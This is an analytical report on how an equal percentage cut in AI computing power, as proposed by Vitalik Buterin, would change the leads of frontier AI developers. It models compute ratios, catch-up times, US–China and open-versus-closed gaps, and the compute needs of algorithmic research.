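# How an equal percentage cut in computing power would change the lead of frontier AI developers

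## The proposed cut and the leads it would meet

An equal percentage cut in computing power is a proposed way to slow the development of advanced artificial intelligence and gain time to prepare for more dangerous systems. Every developer, regardless of size or location, would lose the same share of the chips it uses to train, test and run its models, such as nine in ten for a year or two. Because developers differ greatly in the quality of their models and the number of chips they have, an equal cut could still change the distance between them. It might keep today's leaders ahead or let the companies and states behind them narrow the gap.

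The figures of 90 to 99 percent and one to two years come from *d/acc: one year later* (2025) by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. The post reports progress on "d/acc", his programme for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves and that spread power instead of concentrating it. He discusses the compute cut in his reply to critics from the AI safety community, who objected that defences take decades to build while superintelligent AI might be about six years away.

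Buterin would try liability law first, so that those who use, deploy or build AI systems pay for the harm they cause. He would turn to hardware only if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular". Even then, he would want the ability to make the cut at a critical moment, after warning signs, rather than make it in advance. A 90 percent cut would leave a tenth of the world's compute running, and a 99 percent cut would leave a hundredth. He regards the cut as a stopgap, since what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

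The switch would work through a trusted chip inside industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one without military ties. The signatures would not be tied to particular devices, so the signatories could not authorise one machine without authorising all the others. Consumer hardware would be exempt. Buterin aims for a 90 to 99 percent cut partly so that nobody has to put kill switches in laptops or coerce small countries.

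He contrasts this with a plan he attributes to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in which the United States races to a decisive advantage and then forces China to accept a limit on its machines. Buterin thinks that plan is risky and prefers to limit everyone "on an equal footing". The phrase could mean at least two things. Everyone could lose the same percentage of their computing power, or everyone could come under the same fixed ceiling, called a compute cap. A cap low enough to bind everyone would eliminate the leaders' advantage in chips, while a percentage cut would leave it in place. Buterin does not choose between them, and his switch, read literally, does neither. It stops all the industrial chips at once and leaves each developer with whatever chips it has outside the scheme. He also does not discuss who would gain on whom during the cut, which is a real gap in a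 programme whose stated aim is to spread power.

### What compute is for

In AI, "compute" means computing power. People count it either as a stock of chips or as the number of arithmetic operations a job uses.

A language model consists of weights, many billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces from the text it receives. Training sets those numbers. A program feeds the model passages from a vast collection of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, over and over. Post-training trains an existing model further, on examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to success. Running a model means using the finished weights to answer questions or carry out work. One answer takes very little computing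 power compared with a training run, but the total grows with every user and every step of reasoning.

Research takes compute as well. Before a developer commits to a large training run, it makes many smaller ones to learn which methods keep working as models grow. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, AI companies devote most of their compute spending to experiments. Among smaller developers, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. A deep cut would therefore fall heavily on the search for better methods, and a developer would have to decide how much of that search to give up to keep serving customers.

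The cut would not change the weights of existing models, which are stored as files. A leading company's best model would be as capable after the cut as before, though the company could run far fewer copies of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish their weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify these "open-weight" models.

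A developer's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and better data, lowers the compute needed for a given capability. A developer that learns to do the same job with half the operations doubles its effective compute without buying a chip. A percentage cut would apply only to physical compute.

### Four ways to state a lead

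Headlines usually give a lead in months. That is one of four measures that matter here, and under a cut they can come apart.

The compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. The capability gap is the difference between their best models on a common scale. The calendar lag is the number of months since the leader was at the follower's present capability. Catch-up time is the number of months the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped advancing today.

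Suppose that a leader has ten times the follower's compute. Its best model scores 160 on an index, the follower's scores 150, and both have been gaining one point a month. Then both lose 90 percent of their compute for a year. The leader now gains only a quarter of a point a month, because it has to find its improvements itself, while the follower gains half a point, because it can copy some of the leader's. After twelve months the leader is at 163 and the follower is at 156.

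| Measure | When the cut begins | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio | 10 | 10 |
| Capability gap | 10 points | 7 points |
| Calendar lag | 10 months | 16 months |
| Catch-up time | 10 months | 14 months at the slowed pace, 7 months if the compute returns |

The ratio is unchanged and the gap has shrunk by three points, but the calendar lag has grown by six months because the leader passed 156 four months before the cut and a year of slow progress has followed. Whether catch-up time has risen or fallen depends on what happens next. All the paces are invented, and whether followers would slow down less than leaders is disputed. But the example shows that a lag of "six months" in 2026 may not mean the same thing in a world with a tenth of the compute.

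### How large the leads are in late 2026

People discussing "the lead" tend to conflate three different leads: a leading company's over its close rival, American developers' over Chinese ones, and closed models' over open ones. The figures differ for each.

The lead among the top companies is short and passes from one to another. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5 in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 moved slightly ahead in December, Gemini 3.1 Pro overtook it in February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro took the lead in March. Some of these gains were a point or less, while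 the uncertainty around a single model's score is several points. It is therefore hard to speak of one company's lead in the same sense as America's.

The American lead over China is longer and has lasted. Epoch AI compared models up to December 2025 and found that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In late 2026, the careers and research organisation 80,000 Hours gave a figure of six and a half months.

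Estimates of how far Chinese models trail Western ones depend a good deal on the test used. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* noted that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, about four months after a comparable Western model appeared, but it also gave reasons to think the true lag is longer. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment had compared results on public tests, whose questions anyone can read, and private tests, whose questions are secret. Chinese models trailed by four to six months on the public tests and by eight to ten on the private ones. He suspects that Chinese developers tailor their models to the public tests, possibly without meaning to. His analysis predates GLM-5.2, but a US government study in May found a similar gap.

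Results that a developer chooses to publish about its own model deserve even more caution. The Chinese company Moonshot published 35 benchmark comparisons when it released Kimi K3. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12.

Leads reported as percentages are also hard to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the US and China at a record low of 6 percent, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the preceding twelve months, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Yet Hindustan Times reported that Claude Fable 5 scored about 17 percent higher than GLM-5.2 on the benchmarks of the research firm Artificial Analysis. Both figures are capability gaps, but they come from different tests, and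 neither can be converted into months without knowing how fast scores were rising at the time.

By November 2026, commentary on Chinese AI had become more pessimistic. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* projected that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. It started from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, then considered two recent developments. American rules had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Zhipu had reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tests added to the index in the preceding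 weeks had widened the gap slightly.

The comparison between closed and open-weight models is separate from the national one, but the two overlap because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The overlap is only partial, since Alibaba keeps the weights of some of its best models closed and OpenAI has published an open-weight model. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the closed frontier by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, with an average capability gap of 8 points. These figures seem inconsistent, because 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to cover.

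Part of the explanation is how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. According to its method note, *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, Epoch recalculates the index many times on resampled test scores and counts the open model as having plausibly caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This rule is generous, and a stricter one based on the open model's point estimate gives a lag of six months.

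In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, the skills involved in finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes the two kinds of test behind the new range. On 70 separate tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, GLM-5.2 equalled Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. The Institute also tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out about seven months earlier. The Institute gives the simulated attack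 less weight because it ran few scenarios and could not tell a lack of cyber skill from an inability to stick to a long plan.

Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of cyber tasks. Tom's Hardware, citing an Epoch report, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "in intelligence". If this is the same finding, as seems likely, it covers only cyber tasks and should not be read as a general lag.

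These figures put Chinese and open-weight developers between four and ten months behind, with the longer lags coming from private tests and long tasks. The gap may feel smaller in everyday work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could handle many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue, whereas nobody had used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 of January 2025 for economically valuable work.

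### Who has the compute

The gap between the United States and China is much larger in compute than in capability. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours, but the piece gives this figure in passing, without a derivation, so it is best taken as an order of magnitude. The same piece puts American production of AI computing power at about 50 times China's. The two ratios differ because China gets much of its compute from abroad. Chinese companies buy some American chips legally, get others through smugglers, and above all rent time on chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. American chips should supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. The 16-fold figure is the relevant one for a cut in chips already running, but it depends on whether chips rented abroad count as Chinese.

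The ratio between companies can be just as large. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. These figures measure spending rather than computing power, and MiniMax and Zhipu are start-ups. Chinese technology giants such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are much larger, so the tenfold gap does not apply to every pair of American and Chinese companies.

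The training compute of individual models shows a similar spread. Epoch AI's data list Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about eleven times as much, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 was released in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

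The compute ratio alone predicts a longer lag than the one observed. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that Chinese models would be about 13 months behind if only computing power mattered, twice the actual lag of six and a half months that 80,000 Hours gives. It attributes the difference to distillation. The lag on private tests is eight to ten months, which makes the difference smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Followers get part of their capability from a source other than their own chips, and the effect of an equal cut depends on what happens to that source.

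### Two predictions about the same cut

One prediction is that the leads would survive because every developer would lose the same share of its compute. A developer with ten times its rival's compute would still have ten times as much after both were cut by 90%. It would also keep its weights, staff and unpublished methods. Epoch AI, writing about current conditions rather than a cut, similarly argues that a new technique that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold compute gap unchanged. Followers can overcome the gap only with efficiency gains that help them much more than they help the leaders, and Epoch doubts that such gains are large enough to make up for having a tenth of the compute. It does not rule this out, and it describes its evidence as pretty limited.

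The opposite prediction is that the leads would shrink, because followers can learn from the leader without much compute. The leader's progress depends on experiments, and a 90 percent cut would prevent most of them. A follower's progress depends partly on diffusion, the flow of knowledge and capability from the leader through published papers, researchers who change employers, open weights and the outputs of the leader's models. According to Epoch AI, after OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering, several other developers followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. If followers can still do that under a cut, they would lose a smaller share of their progress than the leader, even though all of them lose the same share of their chips.

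If "lead" means the ratio of the developers' computing power, the prediction that leads survive is true by definition, because an equal percentage cut leaves that ratio unchanged. The cut could still change the capability gap and how soon a follower would catch up once the compute was restored. Both depend on how much the leader and its followers each slow down, and on whether followers have less to copy when the leader makes fewer discoveries.

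## The arithmetic of an equal percentage cut

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as *E* = *A* × *C*, where *C* is a developer's computing power and *A* is the efficiency of its methods. An equal percentage cut divides every developer's *C* by the same number *k*, which is 10 for a 90 percent cut and 100 for a 99 percent cut. Each developer's effective compute becomes *A* × *C* / *k*. The ratio between leader and follower stays the same however deep the cut is, because *k* cancels out.

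An equal percentage cut preserves the ratio between two developers' effective compute even if one has better methods. If the leader has ten times the chips and its methods are twice as good, it has twenty times the effective compute both before and after the cut. Researchers often assume that all developers are equally efficient at a given date. The Epoch AI essay calls this assumption clearly false, although its author made it in an earlier paper.

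Methods would presumably keep improving during the cut, but *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why this need not help poorer developers more. In its model, performance depends on how much a developer spends on compute, along a curve that rises as chips get cheaper and methods improve. The rise lets poorer developers do what only the leader could afford before, which the paper calls the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the same money also buys a better model, and the largest spender benefits from this performance effect like everyone else. Old capabilities therefore spread while the largest spender keeps reaching new ones first. An equal cut moves all developers down the same curve without changing their order.

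The result depends on everyone getting the improvements and on performance having no ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so ten times the computing power now barely improves them.

Some methods work better at larger scale, so a cut would lower *A* as well as *C*. Epoch AI reports experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10<sup>15</sup> training operations, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as many. If efficiency rises as a fixed power of compute, both sides lose the same share of it and their ratio is unchanged. The experiments used far less compute than a frontier model does, so we can only guess whether efficiency follows such a rule at the frontier.

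An equal percentage cut preserves the lead as it stood on the day of the cut, which may be smaller than the lead the leader would have had without it. According to Pilz and colleagues, the largest spenders have historically raised their compute investment much faster than others. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, and that without a cut the leader's compute would grow fivefold a year and the follower's fourfold. After two years the leader would have nearly sixteen times as much. If a cut instead held both at a tenth of their original compute, the ratio would stay at ten. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the compute gap between the United States and China has changed little so far, but it sees reasons for the gap to grow as American companies finish their new data centres.

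### From a ratio to months

If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a follower reaches the leader's present level once that growth has multiplied its own effective compute by the ratio *r*. With ln for the natural logarithm, this gives

lag in years = ln *r* / ln *g*

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. A developer with ten times the effective compute of a rival is then 0.85 years ahead, or about 10 months. A cut would hold compute flat, so only the methods would improve and effective compute would grow threefold a year. The same tenfold advantage would then be a lead of 2.1 years, or about 25 months.

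The inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows four- to sixfold a year and that better methods add a two- to sixfold yearly gain. With these ranges, the tenfold ratio corresponds to 8 to 13 months under present growth and 15 to 40 months with flat compute. The fivefold growth figure is also a long-run average. According to Epoch AI's essay on software progress, capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, so the gap in months between the two cases may be smaller in practice.

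The formula gives a lead of 12 months for the sixteenfold American advantage over China, close to the 13 months that researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimated from the difference in computing power alone. The observed lag is shorter than both figures.

The 25 months are how long catching up would take under the cut. The calendar lag cannot jump to 25 months on the first day, because the leader made its most recent progress at the old speed. Once compute returned and began to grow as before, the same tenfold ratio would again correspond to 10 months. A government that heard its lead had gone from 10 months to 25 and back might wrongly conclude that the developers' relative positions had changed, when the ratio between them had stayed at ten throughout.

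At this growth rate, losing 90 percent of compute would return the largest training runs to their size about 17 months earlier, and losing 99 percent would return them to their size almost three years earlier. If the authorities then let developers add chips at the old growth rate, compute would return to its previous level in the same amount of time. The calculations below assume instead that compute stays flat at the reduced level.

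### What happens to the gap between new models

The capability gap may change even if the compute ratio doesn't, depending on how capability is measured. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) sort common measures by how they respond to compute. They study whether developers with small, fixed budgets eventually catch up with those whose spending keeps growing, but the same formulas show how an equal cut would affect the models that the leader and follower train afterward.

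On an index where each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points, the gap between two developers depends only on the ratio of their effective compute, so an equal percentage cut doesn't change it. Fogelson and colleagues think a scale of this kind may best explain benchmark results, and earlier work on the Epoch Capabilities Index supports this view. The top score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a tenfold ratio is worth about 12 points at that pace. But non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year, which would make the same ratio worth about 5. The conversion is rough and a poor guide to the gap between any particular pair of models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, for example, are only two points apart despite an elevenfold difference in training compute.

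Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, behaves differently because it falls as a power of compute. In the scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues use as their example, halving the part of the loss that training can remove takes about ninety times the compute. Under the same law, a tenfold cut in compute would raise this part of the loss by about 43 percent for both leader and follower, so the difference between them would also grow by about 43 percent.

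The gap would shrink on a third measure, the difference in hours between the models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts, and it rises as a power of compute. Suppose a leader could train a model with a horizon of eight hours and a follower one with a horizon of two hours. If the cut reduced both by a factor of four, the leader's horizon would fall to two hours and the follower's to 30 minutes. The leader's model would still handle tasks four times as long, but the difference would have fallen from six hours to an hour and a half.

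The best way to measure a lead depends on what the measure is for. If a danger arises once models pass a fixed threshold, such as reliably helping a novice through the hard steps of making a weapon, the date when the second developer crosses that threshold matters more than the distance between the two developers.

### The old model as a standing target

The comparison so far covers only models trained after the cut. But the leader would still have the model it trained with its full compute before the cut, and a follower would have to match it.

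Suppose the leader and follower have equally good methods when the cut begins, and both keep their training runs the same length. A new run by the leader has only 1/*k* of the compute that went into its old model, so its methods must become *k* times as efficient to match that model. The follower started with only 1/*r* of the leader's compute, so its methods must become *k* × *r* times as efficient to match the same model. If efficiency improves by a factor *a* each year, the leader needs ln *k* / ln *a* years and the follower needs ln(*k* × *r*) / ln *a* years.

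The table shows the results for a tenfold compute ratio. The times are this report's own calculations from these formulas, and they exclude the months the final run would take.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Leader matches its old model, 90% cut | Follower matches it, 90% cut | Leader matches its old model, 99% cut | Follower matches it, 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
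| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

At the threefold rate, the follower would not catch up to the leader's old model during a two-year cut. With a 90 percent cut, it would need 2.1 years to get back to the level of its own old model and another 2.1 years to reach the leader's. If only the leader stopped and everyone else's compute kept growing, the follower would reach that level in about 10 months. Considering only new training runs, a leader that has to stop is therefore far better off if everyone's compute falls with its own.

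At the faster rate of sixteenfold a year, a follower under a 90 percent cut arrives after 1.7 years, or close to two years with a three-month run included. At sixtyfold, it arrives well within two years even under a 99 percent cut. Ignoring the run itself, the break-even rate for a 90 percent cut is a tenfold gain each year if the cut lasts two years and a hundredfold gain if it lasts one. For a 99 percent cut, the rates are about 32-fold and a thousandfold.

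The best guesses lie close to the line. Epoch AI's essay on software progress puts the yearly gain at around tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The 16-fold and 60-fold rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which measures how fast the compute needed to repeat an already achieved score had fallen since 2023. Its overall estimate is twentyfold, with an interval from 2 to 200. All these figures describe years in which developers had plenty of compute for finding better methods, so they would probably be lower under a cut.

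Scher deliberately kept distilled models in his data, arguing that existing models will in practice help to train later ones. His 16-fold and 60-fold figures therefore already include some of what followers gain by training on leaders' outputs, so adding a separate gain for distillation would count that part twice. The threefold rate comes from older work on pre-training, the initial training on large collections of text, and leaves more room for such an addition.

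The faster rates also do not show how soon the leader could surpass its old model. They measure how little computing power developers need to repeat what a stronger model, or one that used more computing power, has already done. In an example from Epoch AI's essay, the largest model so far took 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Distillation can bring a smaller model closer to it, but does not make another run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations produce a better one. The leader's columns in the table give the time it needs to match its old model. Surpassing that model needs new methods, which may arrive much more slowly.

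### Longer runs and fewer experiments

The formulas assume that a developer with a tenth of the chips trains for as long as before. It could train for longer, but only up to a point, because a developer that starts a long run today forgoes the better methods it could use by starting later. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a critique of Epoch AI's model of this choice, describes the model's rule that the best length is one divided by the rate of improvement. Assuming that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, Epoch AI gets 8.6 months. If the cut stopped chips from improving, the same rule would give about 11 months.

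The time saved by stretching training runs depends on how long they are now. Epoch AI uses three months as a round figure. Stretching a three-month run to 11 months gives it 3.6 times the compute but ends it eight months later, for a net saving of about six months. Leader and follower save the same amount. On Epoch AI's trend, however, frontier runs lengthen by a factor of 1.4 a year and reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, which implies that they already last about seven months. In that case, stretching them further saves less than a month. Stretching runs also saves little time when methods improve quickly. If methods improve sixteenfold a year, the best run lasts little more than four months, and a developer used to three-month runs gains about a week.

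A developer could offset more of the cut by changing how it divides its compute. The cut applies to the total, and Epoch AI found that developers use more of their compute for experiments than for final training runs. Suppose a final run normally takes a fifth of a developer's compute. After a 90 percent cut, the developer could put all its remaining compute into one run half the size of the old one. Its methods would then need to improve twofold instead of tenfold to match the old model.

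During the run, though, the developer would have no computing power left for customers or experiments. The whole calculation depends on efficiency gains that come from experiments, so a developer can do this once, perhaps near the end of the cut, but could hardly keep it up for two years. Followers could do the same, which would lower the efficiency gain they need by the same factor of five, from a hundredfold to twentyfold. At the threefold rate, that takes about a year and a half off the 4.2 years, so a follower would still be short of the old frontier when a two-year cut ended.

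### Weights that outlast the cut

Both sides would also keep their existing models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips in a single cluster can run it. A leader with 100,000 chips would have 1,000 left after a 99 percent cut. It could serve a hundredth of its former customers, but it could still easily use its best model for its own research.

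It could also improve that model through post-training. Scher believes that most models in his data used less than a tenth as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, though he names xAI's Grok 4 as an exception. If so, a developer that lost 90 percent of its compute would still have enough for a full round of post-training at the old scale. The share has probably risen as developers have turned to reinforcement learning, so this estimate is optimistic for 2026.

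A single post-training innovation can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, according to one estimate in Epoch AI's survey. For early reasoning models, the estimate was roughly tenfold on tests of science and mathematics. A tenfold gain would offset a 90 percent cut in computing power.

The cut does not divide the compute behind existing models by *k*, because that compute is already spent. If the leader and the follower apply the same improvement to their existing models, the ratio *r* between them stays the same. A follower that relies on a new training run falls further behind. Suppose the leader gains tenfold from post-training at the start of a 90 percent cut. The follower's methods must then improve a thousandfold before a new run can match the leader's model, which takes 6.3 years instead of 4.2 at threefold a year. For the follower, this is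 the same as a 99 percent cut with no improvement in the leader's model.

A stronger base model may also gain more from the same post-training. Epoch AI's essay suggests that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, from 2019, and became important only at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. If that pattern continues, the developer with the stronger base model would gain more from each new idea, slightly widening the gap. The evidence is thin, and the same essay lists the rate of progress in post-training among the big open problems.

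Followers can partly compensate by using open-weight models. A company with a mediocre model could drop it and post-train the best open one instead. It would then start from the open frontier, which trails the closed frontier by much less than many small developers do. This helps weak followers catch up with strong ones, but it doesn't bring the best open model closer to a leader that keeps improving its own.

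### Whether the leader can still move

The two calculations agree as long as no developer gains much from a reduced budget. At the threefold rate and a 90 percent cut, neither side can train a better model from scratch within two years, so their order does not change. The lead is in danger when followers find a way to improve their models that the leader cannot use to improve its own further.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers a leading company that stops making bigger training runs and later resumes. The company might continue at its old pace from where it stopped, having lost part of its lead, or it might quickly jump to where it would have been without the pause. AI Impacts expects something in between, partly because developers learn from each run how to do the next. For example, a very large run would go better for a company that had done one a tenth as large the year before.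 Under an equal cut, followers miss those lessons too, but unlike the leader, they can make progress by repeating what a developer ahead of them did before the cut.

Suppose the effective compute behind the leader's best model grows by a factor *L* a year during the cut and the follower's by a factor *F*, counting every source of improvement. After *t* years, a starting ratio of *r* between them becomes *r* × (*L* / *F*)<sup>*t*</sup>. If the two factors are equal, the tenfold lead stays tenfold however long the cut lasts. If the leader makes no progress (*L* = 1), a follower needs to improve about 3.2-fold a year to catch up in two years. If the leader can still double its effective compute each year by post-training the model it has, the follower needs to improve about 6.3-fold a year to catch up in the same time.

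## Finding better methods with less compute

The arithmetic so far takes the yearly gain in efficiency as given, but developers need compute to find that gain. Small test runs are not always enough. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

Searching for better methods costs far more than the runs that produce finished models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6 percent of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The figures were 12.3 percent of $216 million at Zhipu and 22.6 percent of $141 million at MiniMax, whose totals come from their stock-market filings. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never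 released. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about the cost of one video model, and would be about 12 percent without its video models. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of computing operations than of spending.

OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A 90 percent cut would leave it with $5 billion worth, about what it spent on research compute in 2024, and it would also have to serve its customers with that compute. A 99 percent cut would leave it with $500 million worth, still more than MiniMax and Zhipu together spent on research in the periods their filings cover. The same cut would leave each of those two companies with one or two million dollars' worth, based on that research spending.

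### How much discovery would slow

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of how fast to develop AI, treats the speed of research as a power of research compute. If the power is one half, for example, four times the compute doubles the speed. Losing 90 percent of compute would then slow research 3.2-fold, and losing 99 percent would slow it tenfold. A leader with ten times the follower's research compute would find improvements 3.2 times as fast as the follower, both before and after an equal percentage cut.

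An equal slowdown in research protects the leader, because followers take longer to match its old model, which remains as capable as before. If methods improve tenfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs two years to match that model under a 90 percent cut. If the cut also slows research 3.2-fold, methods improve only about twofold a year, and the follower needs more than six years. The 3.2-fold figure assumes that the speed of research is proportional to the square root of compute, and the calculation applies only to improvements that followers have to discover for themselves.

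There is little evidence on how much AI research depends on compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far researchers' work can replace compute. In its main model, the two are close substitutes, so a developer could offset much of a cut in compute with more or better researchers. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra research work achieves almost nothing without extra compute. The data are too limited to choose between the two models.

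### What small experiments can find

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked at how much compute past discoveries took. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations used to train all the models in the original paper and noted the hardware. The Transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations on a single machine with eight chips.

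Barnett found that a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half of the 36 innovations, as would a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nine of the 36 needed hardly any operations, mostly because they compute the same result more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some of these still need many chips at once. ZeRO, which spreads a training run across machines, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. He concludes that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

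A percentage cut would leave large developers well above those caps, but the compute needed to develop new methods is rising. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the number of operations used grew 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of hardware required grew 2.1-fold a year. If these trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10<sup>24</sup> operations and about 1,000 H100s.

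Suppose a leader starts with 100,000 such chips and a follower with 10,000, and the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed. After a 90 percent cut, the leader could run the median innovation's experiments in three days and the follower in a month. After a 99 percent cut, the leader would need a month and the follower nearly ten months. Both would take about ten times as long as after the smaller cut, but if the cut lasted a year, the follower would spend most of it on one innovation's experiments. A very deep cut might therefore push smaller developers out of this kind of research while leaving the leader able to test a few ideas.

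Barnett probably underestimates how much compute the research used, since papers tend to omit failed experiments and the larger tests that come later. He also couldn't include the unpublished methods of closed developers, and he left out post-training. On the other hand, researchers with less compute could have run smaller experiments and stopped the bad ones sooner.

### Methods that pay off at scale

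Barnett counted innovations without measuring how much each one helped. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by removing modern components from a small Transformer, one at a time, and recording how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components brought less than a twofold gain in efficiency. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design, together brought a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

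The earlier finding that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute also comes from their experiments. They calculate that the gain from switching from the older "Kaplan" rule to the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule grows with compute too. Both are rules for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. The Kaplan rule favoured larger models, while the Chinchilla rule increases model size and training text in proportion.

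The efficiency gains since the LSTM come to 3,360-fold when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the paper's figure for 2023. That total is the product of 352-fold from the Transformer, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule and 2.6-fold from everything else. At 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the total might be only twentyfold. The extrapolation is enormous, since the largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, but it suggests that much of the apparent invention came from applying more compute to two ideas, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. That part of the yearly gain would stop for everyone if a cut held compute flat.

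On these figures, efficiency falls by a little over half with each tenfold reduction in compute. A leader with ten times the follower's compute would therefore have about 23 times the follower's effective compute. An equal percentage cut would preserve that advantage only if efficiency gains rose as a fixed power of compute, and gains from the Chinchilla rule do not. They are almost zero at the small scales on which researchers worked out the Kaplan rule, and greater at larger scales.

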